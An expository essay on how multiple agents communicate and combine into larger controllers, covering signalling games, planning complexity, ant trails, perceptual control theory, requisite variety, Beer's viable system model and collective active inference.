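In this version, a message arrives one step after the agent writes it. To make it arrive before the next ordinary action, we can add a step in which the agents only write and read. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) does this by adding a single bit to the state. When the bit is 1, each agent's only action is to write its latest observation, which the other agent then observes. The bit returns to 0, and the rest of the state doesn't change. The proof applies when the agents' combined observations reveal the full state, all messages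 carry the same penalty, and the messages are observations. The paper also shows that when the penalties are equal, no other language does better than exchanging observations. When they differ, a robot might do better to send one coordinate of its position than both.

Researchers still often keep messages separate. In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the policy receives incoming messages as an input alongside the agent's history. In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) separate messages from ordinary actions to isolate the effects of each, but concede that the distinction is sometimes blurry. For example, a helicopter that changes course also shows its teammates where it is going. The separation is useful for analysis and engineering, but the theory doesn't depend on it. Even the boundary around the environment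 is partly a matter of convenience, since, as Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, one could model the environment as another agent.

### How a signal gets its meaning

Writing a mark in a cell doesn't determine what the mark means. The philosopher David Lewis addressed this problem in *Convention* (1969) with what are now called signalling games. In the simplest one, a sender sees whether it is raining or sunny, which are equally likely, and sets a shared bit to 0 or 1. A receiver, who can't see the weather, reads the bit and picks an umbrella or sunglasses. Both players win if the choice suits the weather.

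The sender and receiver can win every time with the bit, but only 50% of the time without it, because the receiver has to guess. If the bit flips one time in ten after the sender sets it, they win 90% of the time. If the sender instead used three copies of the bit that flip independently, and the receiver followed the majority, they would win 97.2% of the time.

The sender has four deterministic policies: always write 0, always write 1, write 1 for rain, or write 1 for sun. The receiver also has four, so there are 16 joint policies. With a reliable bit, two of them win every time, two lose every time and the other twelve win half the time. In one winning policy 1 means rain, and in the other it means sun. Neither player can set the bit's meaning alone. If the sender writes 1 for rain and the receiver takes sunglasses on reading 1, they always lose, even though the bit carries full information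 about the weather.

A bit therefore means rain when the sender's policy is to send it for rain and the receiver's policy is to respond to it with the umbrella. The choice between the two winning conventions is arbitrary, so something outside the game has to settle it, such as an agreement, a precedent or trial and error.

### Why planning for two is harder

Planning is much harder when agents cannot share their observations. For a single agent that sees only part of the state, finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved that for two or more agents the problem is *NEXP-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Both results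 assume that the number of steps is smaller than the number of states.

In the worst case, exact methods take exponential time for one agent and most likely doubly exponential time for two. Doubly exponential time grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. At *n* = 10, 2ⁿ is 1,024, but 2 to the power 1,024 has 309 digits.

A single agent can compress its history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state, and work out the best action for each belief. An agent with a partner can't plan this way, because its best action also depends on what the partner will do. The partner's action depends on what the partner has seen, which the agent doesn't know. The planner therefore has to choose whole policies for both agents together, taking into account every combination of their histories.

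The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles from a given set can cover a square grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible and a particular tile sits in the top left corner. In the task, the environment picks two positions at random and shows one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its position. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, incompatible tiles for neighbouring positions, or the wrong tile for the corner.

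Neither agent knows the other's position, so they can avoid all losses only if both follow the same complete and correct tiling. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the environment needs just 40 steps to show the positions, but each policy has to specify a tile for more than a million possible positions. If the agents could tell each other their positions, they would only need two tiles that suited those two positions.

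### When a team can plan as one agent

Pynadath and Tambe proved that free communication removes the extra difficulty of planning for several agents instead of one. They assume that the agents share a reward and that messages are instant, noiseless and able to carry an agent's entire observation. Suppose the team has a plan in which some agents keep quiet or lie. If everyone reports everything instead, each agent can work out which messages the old plan would have produced and act as before, so full reporting never does worse. Once all the agents have the same history, a planner can treat their observations as one large observation and their actions as one large action, which gives a single-agent POMDP.

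| Messages | Each agent sees the full state | Combined observations reveal the state | Combined observations leave it uncertain | No agent observes anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Possibly costly | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The entries are complexity classes for which the planning problem is complete, and P is the easiest. Messages that carry a penalty don't make planning easier in the worst case, because the penalty may be too high to justify sending them, as Goldman and Zilberstein point out. An easier problem also doesn't imply a better result. For example, disconnecting all the sensors reduces the complexity from NEXP to NP, but the team will usually receive less reward.

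Sharing information improves performance more in some tasks than in others. In *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) let agents that are in contact pool their histories on a *blackboard*, a memory they can all read, while the others rely on their own memories. In one standard test problem, two agents face two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Over ten steps, the best policies scored 15.18 without sharing, 34.72 with partial sharing and 60.51 with full sharing. In a firefighting problem over five steps, full sharing improved the score only from −7.07 to −6.98.

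The reduction to a single agent depends on a common reward and a common plan. Two players of matching pennies who shared every observation would still want opposite outcomes. Two robots that know the same facts can still fail to meet if two meeting places are equally good and each picks a different one. Pynadath and Tambe avoid this second problem by designing the policies jointly and assuming that every agent knows the model, knows that the others know it, and so on.

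Communication is also not always necessary for a group to act as one. Agents that each see the full state can follow a joint plan without communicating, and identical programs given identical inputs will act the same way. The theorem shows that a team can have the same planning problem as one agent, but whether the team *is* an agent depends on further conditions, which differ between theories. In active inference, for example, these conditions concern how the members are coupled, as de Vries (2026) discusses in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*.

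### Trails and other traces

Some animals coordinate almost entirely through the state of their shared environment. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the term *stigmergy* in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a nest without a plan or a supervisor. A termite puts down a pellet of soil, and the growing structure prompts other termites to add to it. They build the pellets up into pillars and join neighbouring pillars into arches. Each termite responds to the work already done, so it doesn't need to meet the termites that did it.

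Ants communicate through their shared environment by laying pheromone, a scent that other ants follow. In *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant*, Goss, Aron and colleagues (1989) connected a laboratory nest to a food source by a bridge with two branches, one twice as long as the other. Argentine ants lay pheromone in both directions. At first they chose either branch, but those that took the short one returned sooner, so its trail strengthened faster and attracted more ants. Eventually most of the traffic used the short branch, without any ant having to compare the two lengths.

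In another version of the experiment, the colony had only the long branch for 30 minutes before the short one became available. Most of the ants then stayed on the long branch, because the established trail kept attracting ants, which renewed it with more pheromone.

Deneubourg and colleagues fitted a formula to the choices of Argentine ants in 1990. If *A* and *B* are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, the next ant chooses branch A with probability

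$$p_A = \frac{(20 + A)^2}{(20 + A)^2 + (20 + B)^2}$$

With no earlier traffic, the probability is 50%. A lead of 10 ants to none raises it to 69%, and a lead of 100 to none raises it to 97%.

The formula omits evaporation, which determines how long the trail keeps a record of past traffic. If a fraction *ρ* of the pheromone evaporates each minute, a deposit made *k* minutes ago retains (1 − *ρ*)ᵏ of its strength. Suppose 10 ants a minute use the old branch for 30 minutes before a new branch opens, and let *A* and *B* in the formula stand for the remaining pheromone, in units of one ant's fresh deposit.

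| Evaporation per minute | Half-life | Trail on the old branch | Chance that the next ant tries the new branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 minute | 20 | 20% |
| 10% | 6.6 minutes | 96 | 2.9% |
| 1% | 69 minutes | 260 | 0.5% |

Slow evaporation preserves a useful route during a quiet spell but makes it harder for the colony to switch to a better one. Fast evaporation has the opposite effect. The best rate depends on how quickly the food sources change.

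### Language models with a shared board

Agents built on language models can read and write text, so a file or message board can serve as their shared state. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, where agents had to answer questions using data from somewhere in a large, mixed collection of files. A main agent posted requests for information on a shared board. Other agents, each responsible for some of the files or for general searches, read the requests and volunteered when they could help, so the main agent didn't need to know in advance what each of them could do.

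On three benchmarks, the system's success rate on the whole task was 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative. Gains of that size would raise a 30% success rate to 34% and 47%. The alternatives included one in which a central agent assigned the work. The improvement in finding the right files was smaller, at up to 9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared memory, because the board also changed who decided which agent would do what. The main agent still set the requests, so coordination was more centralised than in an ant trail.

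### Does communication require intention?

One might object that all this describes influence, not communication. In *Meaning* (1957), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that a speaker means something by an utterance only if he intends it to affect the audience through their recognition of that intention. Someone who secretly leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene may want the detective to suspect that man, but he hasn't told the detective anything. By this standard, ants don't mean anything by their trails, and neither does a sender who sets a bit out of habit.

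The shared-state account needs some restriction, because without one, a burglar who leaves footprints would count as communicating with the police. Biologists use a restriction that doesn't mention intention. John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act that changes the behaviour of others, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receivers' response also evolved. An ant trail meets this definition. A mosquito that finds a person by following exhaled carbon dioxide is using a *cue*, because breathing out didn't evolve for its effect on mosquitoes.

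Signalling can arise through learning as well as evolution. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to Signal* (2009) that two simple learners, who repeat choices in proportion to the rewards those choices have earned, reach perfect signalling with probability 1 in Lewis's game with two equally likely states. Neither learner needs a model of the other or an intention about the other's beliefs.

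Grice's distinction still matters for agents that model each other. A detective who discovers that someone planted the handkerchief will disregard it, but a friend's warning still works when the listener recognizes the friend's intention. The nested beliefs described earlier can represent this difference because they let the receiver's response depend on its model of why the sender acted. The channel is the same in both cases, and intention is a property of the policies that write and read the shared state.

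Some theories of teamwork require a member who finds that the goal has been reached to make this a *mutual belief*, so that everyone believes it, believes that the others believe it, and so on. Pynadath and Tambe value mutual belief only for the losses it prevents. In one rule they examine, an agent announces success if the probability that its teammates haven't noticed, multiplied by the penalty for their carrying on, exceeds the penalty for sending the message. If the probability is 20% and the penalties are 50 for carrying on and 4 for the message, the agent should speak, because 10 is more than 4. But one message creates mutual belief here only because the model assumes that the agents already have common knowledge of what it means and that it always arrives. The learners in Lewis's game, by contrast, have to develop their convention through play.

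## How do feedback loops nest, and when do several controllers act as one?

Two thermostats in one room affect each other without exchanging messages, because the heat each one turns on changes the temperature the other senses. Their feedback loops act side by side on the same variable. Loops can also nest, with one loop setting the goal of another. Organisms and organisations use both arrangements, and for either arrangement we can ask whether the loops together amount to a single controller.

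### Loops that set goals for other loops

A thermostat holds a room at the temperature on its dial, but something else must set the dial. In *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), the American control theorist William Powers considered what happens when another control loop sets it. His *perceptual control theory* holds that organisms act to keep their perceptions at reference values, using many loops arranged in levels. According to the textbook *Introduction to Modern Psychology*, a higher loop computes its perception from lower-level perceptions, and its output sets a lower loop's reference value instead of moving a muscle.

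Suppose a driver has an hour to cover 80 km. Three loops are at work:

- The top loop compares the expected arrival time with the time of the appointment. Its output is a reference value for speed, at first 80 km/h.
- The middle loop compares the speedometer with that reference. Its output is a reference position for the accelerator pedal.
- The bottom loop compares the felt position of the foot with the reference position. Its output is muscle tension.

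Roadworks delay the car, and after 15 minutes it has covered only 10 km. Covering the remaining 70 km in 45 minutes requires 93 km/h, so the top loop raises the speed reference. This increases the error in the middle loop, which moves the pedal reference, and the leg muscles tense until the foot reaches the new position. When the car later slows on a hill, the middle loop moves the pedal reference further while the speed reference stays almost the same. If the pedal is stiff, the bottom loop pushes harder and the other two loops don't have to respond.

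Engineers call this arrangement cascade control. *The cerebellum could solve the motor error problem through error increase prediction* (2014) notes that each level protects the levels above it from disturbances, as long as the lower levels work faster. The textbook chapter *Hierarchical Control* describes the lower layers as a "virtual body" for the layer above, which sends them commands and receives a simplified picture of the world.

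Lower loops must be faster than the loops above them, or the higher loop overcorrects. Suppose someone comes home to a room at 10°C and wants it at 20°C. At regular intervals she reads the thermometer and turns the dial up by as many degrees as the room is short. If the heating closes the whole gap between dial and room before her next reading, she turns the dial to 20 once and is finished. If it closes only a tenth of the gap, the room is at 11°C when she next looks, so she turns the dial to 29. Her fifth turn brings the dial to 43, and the room later reaches 26°C before it starts to cool. Active inference relies on a similar separation of timescales.

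*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* (Matić, Valerjev and Gomez-Marin, 2021) describes a robot arm built on Powers's scheme. The lower loops controlled quantities such as the hand's reach and height, 200 times a second and with a delay of 5 to 10 milliseconds. The upper loops controlled what a camera and a drawing tablet registered, 30 times a second and with a delay of 180 to 190 milliseconds. The upper loops' outputs set the reference values for the lower loops. The arm adapted without reprogramming when the researchers blocked its wrist, tilted the writing surface, lengthened its hand with a tool or rotated its visual system.

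The robot shows that the scheme works with real delays and noise, but not that brains use it. Matić and colleagues also cite animal experiments that suggest some kind of hierarchy. Cats with severed spinal cords can learn to walk on a treadmill, and rats with damage to the motor cortex still move well in stable surroundings but not in rapidly changing ones. These results suggest that lower levels can work alone, but they don't show that higher levels normally act by setting reference values.

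The scheme also doesn't explain what sets the highest reference value. The experimenter set it for the robot. *Introduction to Modern Psychology* tentatively proposes eleven levels for human beings and says that nobody knows what sets the reference at the top.

This kind of nesting differs from composition. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* distinguishes hierarchies of control, in which a higher unit commands lower ones, from hierarchies of embedment, in which a whole consists of parts. A sergeant commands soldiers but is not made of them; sergeant and soldiers are all parts of a platoon. If the driver's three loops form one larger controller, that controller is the whole stack, and its goal is the top loop's reference value.

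### A slow loop that rewires a fast one

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described another kind of nesting, in which a slow loop changes how a fast loop responds. If an installer swaps a thermostat's heating and cooling wires, the thermostat cools a cold room. Each correction then makes the error worse, and changing the dial setting does not help.

Ashby's outer loop monitors an *essential variable*, which must stay within certain limits for the system to survive. If the variable is temperature, with limits of, say, 15 and 25°C, the outer loop does nothing while the temperature stays in that range. When the temperature leaves the range, the outer loop keeps changing the wiring at random until the temperature stays within the limits. Ashby called a system with this double loop *ultrastable*.

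A random search for the right setting of one two-way switch takes two tries on average. If ten switches must all be right at once, it takes 1,024. But if each switch had its own essential variable, the outer loops could set them one at a time in about 20 tries. Large systems can therefore adapt much faster when they consist of smaller loops that adapt separately.

### The law of requisite variety

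In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby showed that a regulator needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. Suppose that, for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby measured *variety* by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, which turns the division into a subtraction:

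$$V(\text{outcomes}) \ge V(\text{disturbances}) - V(\text{responses})$$

This is the *law of requisite variety*. For example, suppose the weather would leave an unheated room at 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 or 20°C, and a heater can add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. With six disturbances and three responses, there must be at least two outcomes. The best policy adds 8, 4 or 0 degrees when the room would be at 10, 14 or 18°C, which brings it to 18°C, and does the same at 12, 16 or 20°C, which brings it to 20°C. To get a single outcome, the heater would need six settings.

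The law applies only when disturbances would change the outcome without regulation. If the walls were so thick that the room stayed at 18°C in any weather, the heater would need no variety. Even when the law applies, variety is not sufficient, because the regulator also has to pick the right response each time.

Several regulators can have more variety together than any of them alone. A second heater that adds 0, 1 or 2 degrees gives the pair nine different totals, while a second copy of the first heater gives only five, because many combinations produce the same total. In both cases, the extra variety helps only if the heaters' settings add up to the total needed.

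### Two controllers in one room

Suppose two controllers act on the same room and each can heat or cool it. One has a reference value of 20°C and the other has 22°C. Each has a gain of 50, which means that it produces 50 units of output for every degree of error, and each unit changes the room by one degree. With no output from either, the room would be at 10°C. If *d* is this undisturbed temperature, the room settles at

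$$p = \frac{d + O_1 r_1 + O_2 r_2}{1 + O_1 + O_2} = \frac{10 + 50 \times 20 + 50 \times 22}{101} = 20.89$$

A single controller with a gain of 100 and a reference of 21°C would give exactly the same temperature. If the undisturbed temperature fell to 0°C, the room would cool by only 0.1°C in either case. Someone who could change the weather and read the thermometer, but couldn't see the controllers, would conclude that one controller was holding the room near 21°C. Neither controller has that goal, and there is no agreement between them. The goal is the average of their references, weighted by gain.

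The difference shows in the outputs. The first controller produces −44.6 units, which is cooling, and the second produces +55.4, for a net 10.9. A single controller would have produced only the 10.9. The pair produces 100 units in total for the same result, because most of each controller's output cancels the other's.

Real heaters and coolers have limited output, so suppose neither controller can produce more than 20 units in either direction. If the undisturbed temperature lies between 20.4 and 21.6°C, the first controller cools at full power while the second heats at full power. The two outputs cancel, so the room's temperature varies with the weather.

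| Undisturbed temperature | Room with unlimited outputs | Room with outputs capped at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 20.89°C | 20.20°C |
| 20.5°C | 21.00°C | 20.50°C |
| 21.5°C | 21.00°C | 21.50°C |
| 30°C | 21.09°C | 21.76°C |

The pair therefore stops correcting temperatures close to its apparent goal of 21°C. In cold weather, the second controller is stuck at full heat, and the first holds the room near its own reference of 20°C. In hot weather, the first is stuck at full cooling, and the second holds the room near 22°C. The pair had a collective goal of 21°C only while neither controller had reached its maximum output.

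### Collective control

The sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated this effect at a conference in 1993. According to Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control*, an observer who pushed on a variable that two controllers were pulling toward different values would have found it behaving as if a single "virtual controller" held it. The virtual controller's gain was the sum of the two controllers' gains, and its reference value lay between theirs. Taylor calls this a Giant Virtual Controller and extends it to any number of members. Each member senses only a variable that doesn't move much, however hard the member pushes.

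McClelland's controllers also accumulated their outputs, so their effort kept increasing as long as any error remained. Suppose each of our two controllers adds one unit of output per minute for each degree of error, up to the limit of 20. With the room at 21°C, both errors are one degree, in opposite directions. If each starts at 5.5 units, the second reaches its limit after 14.5 minutes. The first then brings the room down to 20°C and keeps it there, offsetting the second's output as it would any outside disturbance. With controllers like these, the virtual controller lasts only while the conflict is escalating.

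Better controllers make the conflict worse, as Powers warned in a passage quoted in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013). Raising both gains in the first example from 50 to 500 brings the room's temperature only 0.1°C closer to 21°C, while the outputs grow to −494.5 and +505.5.

Controllers can share an environment without conflict. Powers (2003), in *PCT and Engineering Control Theory*, simulated many controllers that acted on the same variables, each perceiving a different weighted sum of them. Each kept its perception close to its own reference. For instance, if one person wants two rooms to average 20°C and another wants the first room to be two degrees warmer than the second, temperatures of 21 and 19°C satisfy both. Conflict arises when the perceptions are too similar. Taylor adds that the controllers' perceptions blend as well as their goals. If one controls *x* + *y* and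 the other 1.2*x* + 0.8*y*, an observer may find the pair controlling 1.1*x* + 0.9*y*, which neither perceives.

Taylor uses *collective control* only for cases where all the members of a group are trying to control the same variable, or nearly the same one. Climate change doesn't qualify, because the warming is a side effect of people controlling other things. Wheel ruts that guide later carts along a muddy track don't qualify either. So two groups can each produce a stable pattern in a shared environment, but only a group that is collectively controlling the pattern will resist disturbances to it.

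### Five functions of a viable organisation

An organisation can have a deliberate structure for preventing such conflicts. The British management theorist Stafford Beer described one in his *viable system model*, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and modelled on the human nervous system. It divides the work of regulation into five functions, which he numbered:

| Function | What it does | Example in a bakery firm |
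|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Carries out the basic operations | Two bakeries that supply the same shops |
| System 2 | Stops the operations from destabilising each other | A shared production schedule |
| System 3 | Allocates resources and sets targets for the operations | The operations manager |
| System 4 | Studies the outside world and the future | Market research |
| System 5 | Decides what the organisation is for and what it won't do | The board |

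System 2 is the least obvious of these. Suppose each of two bakeries sees the other's surplus a week late and corrects for it, adding a 5% safety margin. If both bake 10 trays too many, both bake 10.5 too few the next week, then 11 too many. After 20 weeks each is 26.5 trays off, even though each is responding sensibly to what it sees. If both instead respond to a shared schedule, a running estimate of the surplus that gives the latest figure a weight of 30%, the estimated surplus shrinks to 38.5% of its previous size each week and the swings die out. The blog post *The Viable System Model & Multi-Scale Agency* gives a similar simulation of two teams with a three-week delay.

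System 3 sends targets down to System 1 and gets reports back, which is the vertical nesting that Powers described. Requisite variety explains why the reports have to be summaries. A manager can't respond to every event in every bakery, so the bakeries must deal with most events themselves. The model is also recursive, because each bakery is a viable system with its own five functions, and the firm may be a System 1 unit in a larger system. Whether an organisation can hold judgements that its members don't is a separate question.

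The evidence for the model comes mostly from case studies and consulting. Its most famous application was Project Cybersyn, in which Beer helped Salvador Allende's government in Chile design a system for managing nationalised industry. The coup of September 1973 ended the project after about two years, before anyone could learn how well it would work. Case studies of failure don't test the model well either, because an analyst who looks for a weakness in one of five broad functions will usually find one. A better test would be to rate many organisations on the five functions first and then see which survived.

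### Agency as internal control

Beer's model concerns what keeps an organisation viable. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, offer a test of agency based on where control comes from. They start from goal-directedness, which for them requires only that a system return to its path after a disturbance and find that path from different starting points. In their view, a larger *field* that surrounds the system guides this behaviour. For example, a dung beetle uses polarised light in the sky to walk straight away from the dung pile, and it gets lost if an experimenter covers its head.

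A system is an agent to the extent that the guiding fields lie inside it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current carries one of them out. The other is swimming away from noisy children, and her own wish for quiet directs her muscles. Babcock and McShea suppose that this wish is a large pattern of activity in her brain. Only the second swimmer's movement is her own doing. Agency is thus control of the self by the self, and a system generally has more of it when it has more levels of internal control and more of them work in parallel.

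Babcock and McShea's account implies that a bacterium following a trail of food has less agency than one wandering aimlessly, because the food partly controls the first. This seems odd, but they accept it and point out that the wandering bacterium will starve. In their view, organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency.

For groups, Babcock and McShea's account depends on whether something within the group directs its members. They suggest that an ant colony may be the agent in many of its behaviours, with each ant mainly a part of the colony's agency. A firm is directed from within when its managers set targets for its teams. The two thermostats are harder to classify because the air temperature that directs them is outside the group if we count only the devices, but inside it if we count the whole house. Babcock and McShea accept that when a group's boundary is uncertain, its agency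 is uncertain too.

Their notion of control is also weaker than Powers's. They say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B, which requires neither a reference value nor error correction. By this definition, a room would control the thermometer in it. The account therefore measures how much of the causation behind a system's behaviour is internal, which is not quite the same as how well the system pursues a goal.

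### Cybernetic principles for groups of AI agents

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, propose building AI agents on the principles of cybernetics, the study of control and communication that Ashby and Beer helped to develop. They focus on language-model agents that work through thousands of steps and tend to lose sight of the original task. To keep these agents on task, they adapt Ashby's double loop. For a programming agent, a fast loop would restate the goal every 20 to 50 steps. If the same requirements kept failing, a slow loop would reformulate the goal or ask a human. Unlike Ashby's outer loop, which changes how the inner loop responds, this slow loop can change what counts as success.

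Wang and colleagues apply the principle of requisite variety to groups. Several agents together can handle situations too varied for any one of them, and an agent that checks the others' work can catch errors they can't detect themselves. Members may explore, and even temporarily depart from their own goals, as long as a coordinator keeps the whole system within acceptable limits.

This position paper doesn't test the proposals for groups. Its statement of the law of requisite variety also omits the condition that different disturbances must lead to different outcomes under the same response. The benefit of adding agents depends on how much they differ. Following the majority of three checkers helps if their mistakes are independent, as it did with the three copies of a noisy bit, but three checkers that make the same mistakes are no better than one. The open problems Wang and colleagues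 list include how to assign roles, combine conflicting assessments and limit communication overhead.

Language models are better suited to the slower levels of a control hierarchy. *Large Language Models in Sensor-Driven Control Systems* assigns them to the supervisory and planning layers and leaves fast regulation to conventional controllers, which can guarantee exact timing.

### Is nested control too cheap?

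Nested control does not seem to be enough for agency, because many ordinary machines have it. A car's cruise control can set the reference value for a second loop that positions the throttle. The robot arm has eight loops on two levels, yet few people would say it has goals of its own.

One reply is that an agent must have its own reference values. *Beyond reward prediction errors* denies that servos, the controllers engineers build to follow an outside command, can be autonomous agents, because in living organisms the reference values come from within. *Ensoul* (2023) likewise contrasts a thermostat, whose user sets the dial, with natural control systems, which can change their own references. This requirement excludes cruise control and the robot arm, but it is hard to apply while nobody knows what sets the highest reference in a human being. It also doesn't exclude the two thermostats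 as a pair, because no user set the pair's goal of 21°C, which arose from the pair's own parts.

Babcock and McShea would instead count the trivial cases as agents, but with very little agency. They are willing to attribute some to a hurricane, since its rotation directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it, but almost none to a falling rock, which controls no part of itself. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it requires a way to measure degrees of agency. The number of levels is a poor measure, because an engineer could add ten loops that only pass on a reference value without giving the machine more agency. Babcock and McShea treat the link between levels and agency as a rule of thumb.

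*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets a stricter requirement: to be in control, an entity needs the ability to set and reset its goals, a working control loop, enough variety, and subsystems whose goals are aligned. The pair of thermostats has a working loop while it has output capacity left, but its members' goals conflict and it cannot change its reference. If the price of gas doubles, the pair will still hold the room near 21°C. Two housemates who see the bill and agree on 19°C have a slow loop that resets their common goal.

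A single thermostat that lowers its setting when the price rises would also satisfy all four conditions, at least to a small degree. Its designer chose the rule that links the setting to the price, so the objection that its goals are not its own now applies to that rule. But the same objection applies to animals, whose ways of adjusting their goals come partly from evolution.

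## When do active-inference agents together form a larger one?

Active inference defines an agent by its boundary and its dynamics, so the same definition can apply to a group. In this theory, a group is an agent if it has its own Markov blanket, made up of sensory and active states, and its internal states and actions keep its free energy low. Some proponents expect to find such groups everywhere. *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle* (Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues, 2020) describes living things as blankets inside blankets at every level from cells to societies. Whether this is true depends on what a group needs to have its own blanket.

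### Drawing a boundary around a group

De Vries explains the construction with a team of football-playing robots. Each robot is an active-inference agent with sensory states *y*, active states *u* and internal states *s*, and it faces external states *x*. Some of its sensors and actions deal with the ball and the opponents, while others deal with its teammates. We can therefore split *y*, *u* and *x* into outward-facing and inward-facing parts:

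| States of each robot | Example | Role in the team |
|---|---|---|
| Outward-facing sensory | Camera view of the ball | Sensory part of the team's blanket |
| Outward-facing active | Running and kicking | Active part of the team's blanket |
| Outward-facing external | Ball, opponents, edges of the pitch | The team's environment |
| Inward-facing sensory, active and external | Signals between teammates, passing lanes | The team's inside |
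| Internal | Beliefs about the ball and the other players | The team's inside |

When one robot intends to pass, its intention leads it to send a signal into the space between the robots. A teammate's sensors pick up the signal, which changes what the teammate believes. The two robots are communicating through shared state, and the whole exchange is internal processing at the level of the team.

### Three conditions

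Anyone can sort variables in this way, so the sorting alone doesn't make the team an agent. De Vries adds three conditions.

The members must influence each other only through their Markov blankets. One robot's beliefs can affect another's only if the first robot acts on their shared space and the second senses the result. This condition is supposed to ensure that the team's outward-facing states separate its inside from its environment.

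Suppose the ball is equally likely to be on the left or the right. One robot's camera shows the correct side 90% of the time. The robot signals what it sees to a teammate, who receives the signal correctly 90% of the time and believes it. The teammate is then right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so its belief carries information about the ball. But all of that information comes through the camera. If the camera shows left, the teammate believes "left" 90% of the time, wherever the ball is.

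Now suppose that whenever the ball is on the left, an opponent drowns out the radio signal with a false "right". When the camera shows left, the teammate never believes "left" if the ball is there, but believes it 90% of the time if the ball is actually on the right. The camera reading no longer separates the inside from the outside, because the opponent can also influence the teammate through the radio. We could restore the blanket by counting the radio as an outward-facing sensor, but then it would no longer belong to the team's inside.

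The football example has this problem because it puts passing lanes inside the team, even though an opponent can step into one. De Vries presents the example as a sketch, not a derivation. The two thermostats discussed earlier have the same problem, because the weather also affects the air through which they affect each other.

The next condition is a separation of timescales, meaning that each member's own inference must be much faster than the exchange between members. We can then average over the rapid changes inside each member and describe the group with a few slow variables. If each robot in a team settles its beliefs in 50 milliseconds and its teammates signal once a second, the settled beliefs summarize the team well. If signals arrive every 20 milliseconds, the robots act on half-revised beliefs, and what the team does next depends on how far each robot has got in its revision. The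 team may still have a blanket, but there is no simpler description of what is inside it, so we would have to follow every robot in detail to predict what the team does.

The last condition is that the group as a whole has a *steady state*. The group keeps moving and using energy, but the long-run probability *p* of each arrangement stays the same. Apart from a circulating motion that leaves *p* unchanged, the group's internal and active states, written together as *α*, then tend to move towards more probable arrangements (the subscript "col" marks the states of the collective):

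$$\dot{\alpha}_{\text{col}} \propto \nabla_{\alpha_{\text{col}}} \log p(y_{\text{col}}, u_{\text{col}}, s_{\text{col}})$$

A one-variable example is a house whose temperature is normally distributed around 20°C with a variance of 1. The slope of log *p* towards higher temperatures is 2 at 18°C and 1 at 19°C, so the pull back to 20°C weakens as the house gets closer. Without a steady state, there is no fixed *p* whose slope the system could follow. A crowd leaving a stadium, for example, keeps spreading out, so it has no usual arrangement to return to. Teams and firms have a steady state only for a while, because they form, grow and break up.

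De Vries also expects larger agents to respond more predictably, because the members' random fluctuations average out. If 100 members each deviate by about one unit, independently of each other, their average deviates by about 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is then about the environment, which on his account gives the group a reason to seek information. But members influence each other, so their fluctuations are rarely independent. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two members, the average deviates by about 0.46.

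### A network that samples from a spin glass

In *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022) built a network of agents whose group behaviour they could derive exactly. In physics, a *spin glass* is a model of a magnet in which many units each point up (+1) or down (−1), and each connected pair tends either to agree or to disagree.

In their network, every unit is an active-inference agent that sees which way its neighbours point. It assumes that a single hidden variable *z*, which is also up or down, lies behind all of the neighbours' choices. By Bayes' rule, its belief that *z* is up is

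$$P(z = +1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(\zeta + \gamma \Delta)}}$$

Here *Δ* is the number of neighbours pointing up minus the number pointing down, *γ* is how reliable the agent takes its neighbours to be, and *ζ* is its initial bias. The agent then points up with this probability, so it broadcasts its belief to its neighbours. For example, if three neighbours point up and one points down, *γ* is 0.5 and there is no initial bias, the agent points up with 88% probability.

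Physicists call this rule *Glauber dynamics* and use it to draw samples from a spin glass. In the long run, the network visits each arrangement with a probability proportional to *e* to the power −*E*, where the energy *E* is lower the more the neighbours agree (for positive *γ*). The agents' trust in each other corresponds to the magnetic coupling. Each agent only forms a belief about its neighbours, but the network as a whole behaves as if it were lowering *E*, which no agent computes.

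The network can also perform inference. If we fix the positions of some agents and treat those positions as data, the other agents sample from the correct Bayesian posterior given the data. In machine learning, such a network is called a *Boltzmann machine*. With two agents and *γ* = 0.5, holding one agent up makes the other point up 73% of the time.

These results depend on the agents taking turns. Suppose both agents in the pair are free to move. If they update alternately, each update matches the other agent's current position with a probability of 73%, so they agree 73% of the time. If they update simultaneously, with their beliefs and rules unchanged, each tends to match the position the other is leaving, and in the long run they agree only 50% of the time.

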